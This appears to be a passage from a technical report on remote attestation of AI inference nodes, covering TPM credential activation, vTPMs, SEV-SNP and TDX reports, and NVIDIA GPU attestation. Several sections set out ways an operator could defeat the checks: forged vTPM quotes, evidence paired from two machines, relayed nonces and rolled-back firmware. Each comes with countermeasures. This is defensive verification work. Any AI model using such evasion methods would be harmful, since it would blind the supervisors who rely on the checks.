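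6. The node loads both keys into the TPM and runs TPM2_ActivateCredential. The TPM decrypts $E$ with the private half of the EK, takes $N$ from the AK that it has loaded, and checks $T$. If $T$ is correct, it decrypts $C$ and returns $c$.
7. The node sends $c$ back. If it equals the original secret, the verifier records that this AK belongs with this EK.

Suppose the operator submits the laptop's public key as the AK. The laptop cannot decrypt $E$, because the private half of the EK is in the TPM. If the operator passes the message to the TPM with a genuine AK loaded, the TPM computes a different $N$, the check of $T$ fails, and the TPM returns nothing. Loading only the laptop's public key also fails, because the TPM requires the private half of both keys.

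The operator might instead import the laptop's whole key pair, including the private key. The TPM would accept the pair only if the attributes that fix a key to one TPM were not set. The verifier reads those attributes in step 2 and would reject the key. If the operator sends the verifier false attributes, the name computed from them won't match the key's name in the TPM, and activation fails.

The verifier can prepare the message without a TPM. A TPM can do the calculation with the command TPM2_MakeCredential, but the Trusted Computing Group describes this as a convenience that uses none of the TPM's secrets. The secret $c$ can also be a key that decrypts a certificate for the AK. The node can then show that certificate to other verifiers, so they don't have to repeat the exchange.

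Activation happens when a node joins the system, and the TPM produces a quote at each later check. Activation doesn't verify the node's software. It identifies the TPM but not the server the TPM is in, so the supervisor still needs a record of which EK belongs to which server.

### Four places for a TPM

A quote has the same format whether it comes from a chip or a program. Its value as evidence depends on who can access the keys and PCRs. In all four designs below, the boot PCRs should reset at each reboot. The designs differ in what happens to the keys and counters.

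| Place | Who could forge a quote | Do keys and counters survive a reboot? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | Its manufacturer, or anyone who extracts its keys | Yes, inside the chip |
| Processor firmware | The processor's manufacturer, or anyone who breaks into its security firmware | Yes, usually encrypted in flash memory on the motherboard |
| Host's hypervisor | Anyone who controls the host | Only if the host saves them |
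| Protected layer in a confidential VM | The layer's author, the processor's manufacturer, or anyone who breaks the TEE | Not unless the layer can save encrypted state outside the VM |

A separate chip keeps its keys away from all the software on the server, so even an administrator of the example node cannot read them. But the measurements reach the chip over wires on the motherboard, and an operator with physical access may be able to reset the chip or send it the hashes of an approved boot. The operator doesn't need the key, because the TPM itself then signs the false record.

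A firmware TPM runs in a protected part of the main processor. It costs less than a separate TPM chip and avoids the chip's external wires, which an operator could tap. But it shares the processor's security firmware with other functions, so a flaw in one of those could also expose the TPM's keys. The supervisor depends on the processor's manufacturer for both the isolation and the certificate.

A vTPM in the hypervisor suits a cloud because its state can move with the virtual machine to another server. However, the host can also copy that state, which would give two machines the same EK, or restore an older copy, which would return resetCount to an earlier value. The counters in the quote therefore protect against a customer who hides a reboot, but not against the host.

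The last design moves the vTPM into the confidential VM. AMD's current TEE technology for virtual machines, SEV-SNP, provides four privilege levels within each VM. A secure VM service module (SVSM) runs at the highest level and can contain the vTPM, while the operating system runs at a lower level. Neither the host nor an administrator inside the VM can then read the vTPM's keys or rewrite its PCRs.

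A confidential VM loses its memory when it stops, so the simplest SVSM design creates a new EK at every start. No manufacturer has certified this key, so the verifier needs the processor's TEE report to confirm that it is genuine. A new EK reveals that the VM has restarted, but a supervisor who recognises nodes by their EKs has to enrol the node again each time. Keeping the old EK requires encrypted storage outside the VM and a way to release the decryption key only to the right software. The SVSM must also detect when the host returns an old copy of the stored state.

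### A vTPM run by the host proves nothing against the host

Suppose the operator owns the example node and runs the inference stack in a virtual machine, with an ordinary vTPM in the hypervisor. The operator has modified the vTPM program, and the virtual machine is running an unreviewed model. The supervisor sends a nonce and asks for a quote.

The modified program forges a quote without using its real PCRs. It takes the approved values from an earlier quote, hashes them, adds the new nonce and a plausible clock, and signs the result with the AK. Every field passes verification, and the log replays correctly because the operator supplies the one from the approved boot. Credential activation also passed when the node joined, because the EK and the AK really are in the same vTPM.

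No extra check on the quote can fix this, because the host controls everything that goes into it. Evidence that the vTPM is trustworthy has to come from a layer below it. One option is for the server's physical TPM to sign measurements of the hypervisor and the vTPM program, so that a verifier could detect the modified version if it was loaded at boot. But the supervisor then has to approve all of the host's software, and an administrator might still alter the vTPM while it is running. A TEE can provide stronger assurance by preventing the host from accessing the vTPM's memory and including the vTPM in the processor's attestation.

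The weakness matters if the supervisor distrusts the cloud provider. When an AI company rents a node, it controls the inside of the virtual machine, while the provider controls the hypervisor. The AI company cannot modify the provider's vTPM, so the vTPM's quotes are useful evidence to a supervisor who trusts the provider. The quotes are much weaker evidence when the AI developer is also the cloud provider, as when Google runs its own models on its own servers.

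### How the large clouds root their vTPMs

Google offers two kinds of evidence for its confidential VMs. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, evidence from a Google-managed software vTPM covers the bootloader and kernel. AMD's security processor or Intel's TDX module, the component that manages Intel's confidential VMs, signs a separate report about the hardware and firmware.

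On Intel processors, the TDX module also records the rest of the boot chain in its own registers, so the verifier can check the kernel without relying on Google's vTPM. The AMD report covers only the hardware and firmware environment, so the vTPM is the listed source of evidence about the kernel. A supervisor who uses that vTPM is trusting Google about the kernel, even though AMD has signed a genuine report about the same VM.

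Google also runs a verifier, Google Cloud Attestation. It receives a vTPM quote and returns a signed token with information about the VM, which the customer checks against a policy. Google recommends it only if the customer's "trust model allows it", and restricts it to VMs that use AMD SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. With this service, Google provides both the evidence and its verification, which may be acceptable to a supervisor who is checking one of Google's customers.

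Google checks the physical machines that run its customers' VMs. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes servers with several measuring components, for example one for the main processor and one for a network card. Each component has a key with a certificate chain that leads back to the component's manufacturer and contains the component's serial number and a hash of its firmware. The key is stronger evidence of which firmware is running than the version number in a quote, because altered firmware could not use the key certified for the approved version.

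Before Google's job scheduler gives a machine any work, it sends these components nonces and compares their signed measurements with a policy for that machine. A machine that fails gets no customer VMs, and an automated system tries to reinstall its software. Google Cloud attributes most failures to bugs in software updates. These checks make it harder for an intruder, or a single dishonest employee, to tamper with the host unnoticed. But Google writes the policy and is the verifier, so an outside supervisor has to trust Google's report that the host passed.

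Amazon's NitroTPM is likewise a virtual TPM supplied by the provider, as part of the Nitro System, Amazon's own combination of hardware and hypervisor. Its quotes are evidence about a customer's software for anyone who trusts Amazon.

Microsoft puts the vTPM of an Azure confidential VM inside the VM's protected memory, in a firmware layer that the customer's operating system cannot access. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that because the hardware evidence comes through this vTPM, the open-source verifier Trustee treats Azure's AMD and Intel machines as two platforms, separate from servers that deliver the processor's report directly.

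The Azure design protects the vTPM from the host, but the protected layer is still Microsoft's software. Users cannot reproduce the measurements of Azure's firmware, so Continuum, the inference system from Edgeless Systems, by default enforces only the Azure measurements that stay stable. A supervisor who does the same can detect changes to Microsoft's firmware but has to trust Microsoft about what the firmware contains.

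## What a CPU's TEE report adds, and how it is tied to the vTPM

A host that controls an ordinary vTPM can forge every field of its quotes. For a confidential VM, the processor signs a report on the environment in which the VM started, and the host cannot forge that signature without breaking the processor or its firmware. The supervisor of the example node still has to know what the report covers and whether it comes from the same VM as the vTPM's quote.

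### What a confidential VM protects, and from whom

A confidential VM protects its memory and processor state from the host's software. With Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts the VM's data before sending it to main memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a separate program called the TDX module isolates the VM from the host. With SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor on the same chip that runs its own firmware, does much of this work.

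The protection also works against other virtual machines on the server and against the host's administrators. It doesn't guarantee that the VM keeps running, because the host still allocates memory and processor time. Intel states that preventing the host from denying service to a VM is not a goal of TDX. Intel also treats physical attacks that replay old memory contents as out of scope, which matters when the operator owns the server.

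Chip makers built confidential VMs mainly for customers who distrust their cloud provider. In the example node, however, the operator may control both the host and the inside of the VM. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) warns that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many servers, can open a session with full rights inside a confidential VM. The processor's encryption does not stop such a session, so the supervisor has to approve only software that gives the operator no such access. The system the paper describes releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed attestation, and it disables memory dumps in the VM's kernel.

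### The AMD SEV-SNP report

When an SEV-SNP machine launches a confidential VM, the hypervisor hands over the VM's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, the Secure Processor updates a launch digest $L$, which Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes in simplified form as

$$L_{\text{new}} = H(L_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{page} \,\|\, \text{metadata})$$

The final value is the launch measurement, and it stays the same for as long as the VM runs.

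The VM's initial memory pages usually hold virtual firmware, and the operating system loads later, so an unapproved kernel can run in a VM whose launch measurement is correct. On Azure, Microsoft uses the hardware report to verify the firmware and the protected layer that contains the vTPM, and the vTPM's PCRs to verify the operating system.

Once the VM is running, its software requests a report from the Secure Processor. The hypervisor carries the messages, but the VM and the Secure Processor encrypt and number them, so both can detect a change or a replay. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the report's fields. These matter most to a verifier:

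| Field | Contents | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | The launch measurement, 48 bytes | It equals an approved value |
| POLICY | Rules for the VM, fixed at launch | Debugging is off |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes chosen by software in the VM | They contain the expected nonce or hash |
| VMPL | The privilege level that the report is for | It is the level of the expected software |
| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes that the hypervisor supplied at launch | They match the expected configuration, if the system uses them |
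| REPORTED_TCB and three related fields | Security versions of the processor's firmware | They meet the minimum |
| CHIP_ID | An identifier for the chip, or zeros if masked | It is in the supervisor's records |
| SIGNATURE | A signature over everything before it | It leads back to AMD's root key |

If the debug bit in the policy field is 1, the firmware lets the hypervisor use commands that decrypt the VM's memory. The report still has a valid signature, so a verifier that checks only signatures will accept a VM that the host can read.

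The firmware copies the 64-byte REPORT_DATA field into the report without interpreting it. AMD's signature shows that software in the VM supplied those bytes, but not that the information in them is true. A verifier can rely on that information only if it has reason to trust the software that chose the bytes.

VMPL helps identify that software. SEV-SNP numbers its four privilege levels from 0, the highest, to 3. A program can request a report for its own level or a less privileged one. If a vTPM runs at level 0 and the operating system at level 2, an operator with full rights in the operating system therefore cannot obtain a report marked level 0. The host can also request a report about the VM, but the firmware marks it with a special value and fills REPORT_DATA with zeros.

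The firmware usually signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware's security version. AMD certifies the key's public half. A cloud provider can instead load a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), derived from a seed that AMD keeps for that provider. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, list AWS as using the VLEK and Azure the VCEK. A VLEK's certificate identifies the provider but not the chip, so the VCEK is better for a supervisor who wants to recognise a particular server.

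The hypervisor can also switch off signing. The report then has zeros in place of a signature, and a verifier must reject it. Verifiers also have to keep up with changes to the report format. AMD's January 2025 specification describes version 3, while a software library on pkg.go.dev already accepts versions up to 5.

### The Intel TDX quote

Intel calls its signed report a quote, the same word that TPMs use, so it is called a TDX quote here. The VM first gets a report from the TDX module. It passes this to the Quoting Enclave, a protected program that runs on the same machine but outside the VM and signs the report with an attestation key. Schambach and colleagues describe this sequence, and Intel's documentation for its quoting software gives the details of the signatures. A verifier works back from Intel's root key:

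1. Intel's root key leads through an intermediate certificate to the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which belongs to the platform.
2. The PCK signs a report about the Quoting Enclave.
3. That report's data field contains a hash of the enclave's attestation key.
4. The attestation key signs the TDX quote.

If an operator makes an attestation key on a laptop, its hash will not be in the enclave's signed report, and step 3 fails.

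Some fields in the quote closely match AMD's. MRTD holds a measurement of the VM's initial contents, and REPORTDATA holds 64 bytes supplied by the VM. An attributes field includes a debug bit that, when set, gives the host access to the VM's memory and processor state. Intel treats a VM as untrusted if any bit in the debug bit's group is set. The quote also contains a hash of the TDX module and a set of security version numbers.

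Intel suggests using REPORTDATA for a nonce, a public key or a hash of a larger block of data. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses REPORTDATA to tell apart several workloads in one VM. A program in the VM hashes the caller's data together with a description of the workload that made the request, and places the hash in the quote.

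### How RTMRs differ from PCRs

A TDX quote also contains four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software in a TDX VM can extend these registers while the VM is running, whereas an SEV-SNP VM's launch measurement is fixed once the VM starts. Extending an RTMR works the same way as extending a PCR, according to Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain*, and a verifier replays an event log in the same way. RTMRs support only SHA-384, so an attacker has no extra banks to fill. But the four RTMRs have to hold measurements that a TPM can spread over 24 PCRs, so a verifier depends more on the log to tell different kinds of measurement apart.

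The TDX quote includes each RTMR's value in full, while a vTPM quote has only one hash over the selected PCRs. With MRTD, the first code in the VM does not have to measure itself, which removes a weakness of ordinary measured boot.

The RTMRs let a verifier check the kernel on Google Cloud's TDX machines without Google's vTPM. Customers can also add measurements of their own programs to RTMR3. The SEV-SNP report has no runtime registers, so tying it to a vTPM quote matters more than it does for TDX.

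The registers' contents vary between systems, as with PCRs. Phala develops dstack, a system for running containers in confidential VMs. *Attestation Integration*, Phala's guide to the cloud version of dstack, places the kernel in RTMR0. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work at Phala, place a unified kernel image in RTMR1.

### Minimum firmware versions and rollback

A genuine processor with flawed firmware can produce a valid report about a VM that an attacker has compromised. The verifier therefore needs to require a minimum firmware version as well as a valid signature.

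AMD gives a security version number to each part of the firmware that SEV-SNP depends on, including the boot loader and the microcode, which is the processor's updatable code. The firmware packs these numbers into one 64-bit field. A verifier has to compare them one by one, because if it compared the whole field as a single number, a newer microcode version, which occupies the highest bits, could hide an old boot loader. The layout of the field differs between processor generations, so the verifier must know which layout it is reading.

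Replaced firmware could report a false version, as in a TPM, but AMD makes this harder by deriving the VCEK, the key that signs the report, from the firmware version. Firmware at version 5 can compute the keys for version 5 and earlier, but not for version 6. If attackers use a flaw in version 5 to steal its key, a verifier that requires version 6 will still reject the reports they forge.

The host can replace the firmware while confidential VMs are running, and Google Cloud warns its customers that this may happen at any time. In an example from AMD's specification, a server starts with version 1.51.1 and the host provisionally installs 1.51.21. Until the host commits the new version, it can return to 1.51.1, but not to any other. After committing, it can't go back.

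Without a safeguard, an operator could pass a check with new firmware and then return to an old version. AMD prevents this by deriving the signing key from a version that can be no higher than the committed version. A report signed with a version 6 key therefore shows that the host cannot return to version 5 with a live update. The host can set the reported version lower than the installed one, for example while customers fetch new certificates, but cannot set it higher.

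The report also gives the version at launch, and a verifier should apply the minimum to that version too. If the VM started on flawed firmware and the host updated it an hour later, the reported version meets the minimum, but an attacker could have used the flaw during that hour.

Intel publishes lists of security versions, and its verification software compares a TDX quote with them. The result can be "out of date" or "configuration needed" even though the signatures are valid, so the verifier must decide which results to accept. The verifier also needs a recent list, because with an old one it may approve a platform that Intel has since classed as out of date. Intel numbers successive editions of the lists so that a verifier can require a minimum edition.

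The TDX module can also be updated while VMs are running. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only the version should change in attestation results after an update, so the verifier has to allow that change but still reject versions below the minimum.

### Four meanings of "TEE status"

A dashboard that shows "TEE: yes" for the example node could be reporting any of four things, from weakest to strongest:

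| Status | What it means | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The processor supports SEV-SNP or TDX | The feature may be switched off |
| Enabled | The host has switched it on | The inference stack may run in an ordinary VM |
| Report signed | A genuine processor has signed a report about a confidential VM | Debugging may be on, or the firmware may have known flaws |
| Report verified | A verifier has checked the signature and nonce, and found debugging off and the firmware above the minimum | The VM may have started the wrong software, or may not be the one with the inference stack |

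The node's own software can detect the first two, but this isn't attestation, because an altered program can print "SEV-SNP enabled" on a server that has never used it. Reading real measurements locally isn't enough either. The Linux kernel documentation shows that programs on a TDX machine can read MRTD and the RTMRs from files that the kernel provides. A program inside the VM may find these values useful, but a supervisor who receives them without a signed quote can't verify that they are real.

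With the third status, the supervisor has a genuine signature, but a test VM with debugging on can produce one too. A supervisor should therefore ask for the fourth status and a launch measurement that matches its reference value. A verifier's signed results can list these findings separately. Intel's verification service includes the platform's firmware status in its results, and IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for such results, has a separate entry for debugging. The supervisor can then apply a rule to each finding instead of relying on a single "yes".

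### Two valid documents from two machines

Suppose the operator has two machines. Machine A is an ordinary VM that boots the approved inference stack and has a genuine vTPM. Machine B is a confidential VM with an unreviewed model. The supervisor sends a nonce, and the operator passes it to both machines. The operator then returns the vTPM quote from A and the TEE report from B.

Both documents are genuine and fresh. The PCRs match the approved stack, and the TEE report shows a confidential VM with debugging off. The supervisor might conclude that the approved stack is running in a confidential VM, although no such machine exists. Using the same nonce in both documents doesn't prevent this, because the operator can give it to more than one machine.

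On TDX machines, a verifier can avoid the problem by relying on the RTMRs, since they are in the same signed document as MRTD. Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) describes this approach for Google Cloud, where Intel's verification service replays the boot log against the RTMRs and needs no vTPM quote. On Azure, the boot log belongs to the vTPM, so the service has to link the vTPM to the TDX report. A node's GPUs sign their own reports, which need a similar link to the VM.

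### Placing the vTPM's key in the TEE report

On Azure, the protected layer in the confidential VM runs the vTPM and collects a set of claims $C$, including the public half of the vTPM's attestation key (AK). It hashes the claims and puts the result in the report data:

$$\text{REPORT\_DATA} = H(C), \qquad pk_{AK} \in C$$

Intel's chain uses the same method to link the Quoting Enclave to its attestation key. The docs.rs documentation for an open-source library that works with these reports explains that the nonce goes into the vTPM quote. The verifier then makes these checks:

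1. It verifies the TEE report's signature up to AMD or Intel, and checks the debug bit and the firmware versions.
2. It compares the launch measurement with the reference value for Microsoft's protected layer.
3. It hashes the claims and compares the result with the report data.
4. It takes the AK from the claims, and uses it to verify the vTPM quote and its nonce.
5. It replays the event log and compares the PCRs with their reference values.

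If the operator combines A's quote with B's report, step 4 fails because A's vTPM signed the quote with a key that is not in B's claims. If the operator edits the claims to include A's key, step 3 fails because the hash of the claims no longer matches the report. An old quote is rejected because it contains the wrong nonce.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. The operator could start a confidential VM with home-made firmware that places the hash of A's key in the report data. The processor would sign the report, since it does not check what the 64 bytes mean, and steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 would all pass. Only the launch measurement would show that Microsoft's layer did not make the link. The verifier of an SEV-SNP report should also check the privilege level, because an operator with full rights in the operating system might otherwise be able to request a report with a hash they chose.

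The library documented in docs.rs' *Crate az_snp_vtpm* checks a report against AMD's certificates and compares the report's data with the hash of the claims. A verifier needs both checks, but it also needs the launch measurement and the vTPM quote.

The nonce in the vTPM quote shows that the quote is fresh, but the TEE report may be older. Microsoft includes 64 bytes of user data in the claims, so a supervisor can have a nonce placed there as well. Azure also issues a certificate for the AK. A supervisor who checks only that certificate is trusting Microsoft that the key belongs to a confidential VM, while the hardware report provides evidence of this from the processor.

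### Placing the TDX quote's hash in the vTPM quote

On Google Cloud, the vTPM belongs to Google and does not run inside the confidential VM. Phala's dstack links the two in the opposite direction. A program called the guest agent first obtains a TDX quote $T$. It then requests a vTPM quote and supplies the hash of $T$ as the qualifying data, which is the value that a TPM copies into extraData:

$$\text{extraData} = \text{SHA-256}(T)$$

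The hash fills the field of the vTPM quote that would normally hold the verifier's nonce, so the nonce must go in the TDX quote's report data instead. The vTPM could not have signed the hash of $T$ before $T$ existed, so if the TDX quote is fresh, the vTPM quote is too.

The verifier checks the TDX quote's signature against Intel's data, makes sure debugging is off, replays the log for RTMR3 and compares the report data with the expected value. For the vTPM quote, it checks Google's certificate chain, replays the log for the PCRs and compares extraData with its own hash of $T$.

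The last comparison fails if the operator pairs today's TDX quote with yesterday's vTPM quote, or replaces the TDX quote after the vTPM has signed. The hash alone cannot guarantee that both quotes come from the same VM, although Phala concludes that the link ensures this. Any program with access to a vTPM can choose the qualifying data, so the operator could copy $T$ from machine B to machine A and ask A's vTPM to sign its hash, and every signature and hash would be correct.

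To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence that the machine with the vTPM runs an approved version of dstack, whose agent submits only its own VM's TDX quote, and that the operator cannot use the vTPM in any other way. The PCRs can provide some of that evidence, but they come from Google's vTPM, so in dstack's method the supervisor has to trust Google to identify the software that makes the link. On Azure, the processor's own report identifies that software.

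The weakness matters less in dstack than it would elsewhere, because dstack identifies the application mainly by its RTMRs and uses the PCRs as an additional check. If a supervisor needs the PCRs, the approved agent could also put a hash of the nonce and the vTPM's public key in the TDX report data. A quote from A's vTPM would then fail, because B's TDX quote would contain a hash that covers a different key.

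Linking the two documents does not identify the server the VM runs on. On AMD machines, the verifier can compare CHIP_ID with the supervisor's records, unless the host has masked it. Intel's verification software can supply a platform identifier that Intel describes as suitable for checking ownership.

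## How GPUs are included in a node's attestation

The PCRs and the CPU's TEE report describe the software that prepares work for the GPUs, but most of a language model's computation runs on the GPUs. Each GPU has its own memory and firmware, which an SEV-SNP report or a TDX quote does not cover. All measurements of the example node's confidential VM could match their expected values while one of the node's eight GPUs ran outdated firmware with a known flaw. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and its newer Blackwell GPUs can therefore sign their own reports.

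### How a GPU joins a confidential VM

By default, a confidential VM blocks devices from accessing its memory, so a GPU cannot fetch the model's weights directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data instead passes through a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the host can see but that holds only encrypted data. NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the VM and controls the GPU, encrypts the data and places it in the buffer. The GPU copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. Results return the same way.

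When the VM starts, the driver and the GPU's firmware use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a key that an eavesdropper on the host cannot compute. Encryption with this key also detects altered data, and both sides count messages so that a replayed one fails. The key exchange alone does not show that the driver is connected to a real GPU rather than a program imitating one, so the VM also needs a signed report.

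### The signed report and the reference integrity manifest

NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacture and, NVIDIA states, never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. This identity key does not sign the reports itself. As Schambach and colleagues explain, the GPU derives an attestation key from measurements at each boot and signs its public half with the identity key. One check of a GPU then runs like this:

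1. The verifier sends a nonce, and software in the VM passes it to the GPU through the driver.
2. The GPU returns a report with its measurements and the nonce, signed with the attestation key.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain to NVIDIA's root key and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether any certificate has been withdrawn.
4. It checks the report's signature and nonce.
5. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card, and fetches the reference integrity manifests for those versions.
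6. It checks the signatures on the manifests and compares each measurement with the expected value.

A reference integrity manifest (RIM) is a signed file in which a manufacturer lists the measurements a particular version of a component should give. NVIDIA publishes its manifests through an online service. An IETF wiki page shows separate entries for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network card firmware and NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs within a server.

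Because the verifier fetches the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports, an old version can pass. Suppose the operator of the example node installs a two-year-old VBIOS with a known flaw. The verifier fetches the manifest for that version, and every measurement matches. The GPU's secure boot does not prevent this if NVIDIA's signature on the old firmware is still valid. Spina and colleagues therefore require a minimum version for both the driver and the VBIOS. NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate behind a manifest, but a supervisor who relies on that has to wait for NVIDIA to act.

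It is less clear how much of the driver the GPU's report covers. A user asked about this on NVIDIA's forum in the post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* Part of the driver runs on the CPU inside the VM, where an operator with full rights could try to alter it, so the verifier should also check the driver through the VM's measurements. The GPU's report doesn't identify the AI model in the GPU's memory, so a GPU can pass attestation with any model loaded.

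### NVIDIA's verification service and its token

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) can carry out these checks for the supervisor. The node sends it the GPU's evidence, and NRAS fetches the manifests, compares the measurements and returns a signed token. The token has an overall result, true or false, and a digest of a more detailed set of findings. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the possible entries. These matter most for the example node:

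| Entry | What it records | What the supervisor should require |
|---|---|---|
| eat_nonce | The nonce used for the check | The nonce for this check of the node |
| measres | Whether the measurements match the manifests | Success |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | The versions on this GPU | At least the minimum |
| secboot | Whether the GPU's secure boot is on | True |
| dbgstat | Whether debugging is possible | Disabled |
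| Certificate status | Valid, expired, invalid or revoked | Valid for the report and both manifests |
| ueid | An identifier for the GPU | In the supervisor's records, and different for each GPU |

A supervisor needs more than the overall result, because that result does not show whether a GPU is one of the eight in the node or whether its firmware meets the supervisor's minimum.

A verifier can instead check the GPU's report itself. It then sees the individual measurements and doesn't have to trust NRAS to have applied the checks correctly, but it still depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the certificates and the reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the company's own program for such checks still contacts its manifest and revocation services. Spina and colleagues describe the difference as one of trust anchors. With a token, the supervisor trusts NVIDIA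 as the operator of an online service as well as the manufacturer of the GPU. The draft does not rank the two arrangements, but it requires the node to disclose which one it uses.

NVIDIA labels the route through its cloud service, NRAS, "Most Secure" and reports that the service runs in an attested enclave. This route may suit a customer without their own verifier, but a supervisor may have other concerns, such as privacy. NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the GPUs' unique identities through the service, so it could learn which GPUs someone is checking, and when.

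NVIDIA's local verifier both collects and evaluates the evidence, which is convenient for a customer checking a rented GPU from inside their own VM. In the example node, the operator controls the inside of the VM and could alter the program, so its result provides no more assurance than the operator's own claim. The supervisor should have the signed report sent to a verifier outside the operator's control, or obtain a token from NRAS with a nonce the operator did not choose.

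A verifier also has to support the GPU model it is checking. When Schambach and colleagues tested an H200 with the open-source verifier Trustee, it did not recognise some of the measurements in the GPU's report. The researchers skipped those measurements, which was reasonable for a speed test, but a verifier that did the same in real use could pass a GPU it had only partly checked.

### Tying the CPU and GPU reports to one session

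The CPU and GPU reports have separate signatures and certificate chains, and often separate verifiers. For a TDX VM with an NVIDIA GPU, Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own service for the CPU and NRAS for the GPU. An operator could try to pair a current CPU report with an old report from a GPU that has since failed.

Spina and colleagues prevent this by deriving both nonces from the same inputs. One input is a fresh challenge $c$ from the verifier. The other can be $h$, a hash of the public key that the node uses for its encrypted connection to the outside. The draft does not prescribe a formula, but this one would work:

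$$n_{\text{CPU}} = H(\text{"CPU"} \,\|\, h \,\|\, c), \qquad n_{\text{GPU}} = H(\text{"GPU"} \,\|\, h \,\|\, c)$$

The verifier knows $h$ and $c$, so it can calculate both nonces and compare them with the ones in the reports. This check rejects an old GPU report, because its nonce depends on an old $c$, and a report made for a different connection, because $h$ is different.

As with a vTPM quote and a TEE report, correct nonces don't prove that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same server. The operator could send $n_{\text{GPU}}$ to a well-maintained GPU in another building. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence that the VM runs approved software and that this software accepts a report only from the GPU it shares an encrypted session with. The CPU's report and the VM's measurements can provide that evidence, so a GPU report is of limited use without them.

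Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, listed this among the industry's unsolved challenges in the description of a June conference talk. The challenge is to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay or substitute the components' evidence.

### One failing GPU fails the node

In their draft, Spina and colleagues call for a separate report from each GPU in a multi-GPU node, a verdict on each, and the total number of GPUs. If any GPU fails, the node fails, and they call for trust to be revoked immediately.

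If seven of the example node's GPUs pass but the eighth has a VBIOS below the minimum version, the node fails, even if its CPU and kernel pass. This strict rule makes sense when an inference program has divided a large model among all eight GPUs. Every answer then depends on the eighth GPU, and a flaw there could expose or alter part of the computation.

Under the draft, the supervisor can make GPU attestation optional. If it is optional and the node has no GPU, the GPU result is "N/A" and does not affect the node's verdict. The supervisor of the example node should therefore make GPU attestation mandatory and require eight reports with eight different identifiers. Otherwise, the operator might leave out the failing GPU or submit two reports from a healthy one.

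Frequent checks take time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs to collect and verify the evidence for one TDX VM and one H200. That figure excludes network delay, because the verifier ran on the same server, and it omits one check of Intel's signature, because the system was a pre-production model. They did not test eight GPUs. Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out whether their deployment can check every GPU at short intervals. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as typically a single event at startup that does not slow later requests, but a supervisor who accepts only that check gets no evidence of the GPU's later state.

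### What NVIDIA supports for a node, a rack and a training cluster

Sources from 2026 disagree about whether GPU attestation works for more than one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) said that GPU confidential computing did not yet support multi-GPU workloads. An NVIDIA post that was online by early July describes support for up to eight GPUs on Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 systems, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

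For a single node, NVIDIA's account is the current one. Ansari took the statement from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues and did not test it. By August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed a mode called Protected PCIe, in which eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches belong to one VM. They listed the Blackwell B200 only for single-GPU use, so multi-GPU support came later. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that systems with eight B200s work with NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

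The coverage depends on the hardware and on the number of machines:

| Scale | What NVIDIA supports or describes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One Hopper or B200 GPU | One GPU in one confidential VM | Models that need several GPUs |
| Node with eight Hopper GPUs | All eight in one VM | NVLink traffic is unencrypted |
| Node with eight B200 or B300 GPUs | All eight in one VM, with NVLink encryption | Traffic to other nodes |
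| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with encrypted connections | Attesting all the parts as one system |
| Training cluster | Separate evidence from each node or rack | Which machines took part, and the traffic between them |

If the example node has H100s, its unencrypted NVLink traffic is a weakness. NVIDIA explains that a Hopper GPU can encrypt this traffic only by passing it through an extra component, which slows some workloads, so Protected PCIe treats NVLink as trusted and sends the data in plain text. A reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, concedes that a physical attack could compromise the data, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain. A supervisor worried about an operator with physical access should therefore prefer Blackwell.

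Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protection to a rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* repeats the company's claim that the system offers hardware-level attestation. Nertney and Gilson, who work on the system's attestation, mention a multi-node solution but still describe it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as a single system.

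Ansari's broader conclusion still holds for a large training run, which can span hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Attesting a run on 1,000 GPUs in nodes of eight would require evidence from 125 CPU environments as well as 1,000 GPU reports. Even if all the evidence passed, the supervisor would not know whether the nodes had worked on the same run or whether an undeclared 126th node had taken part.

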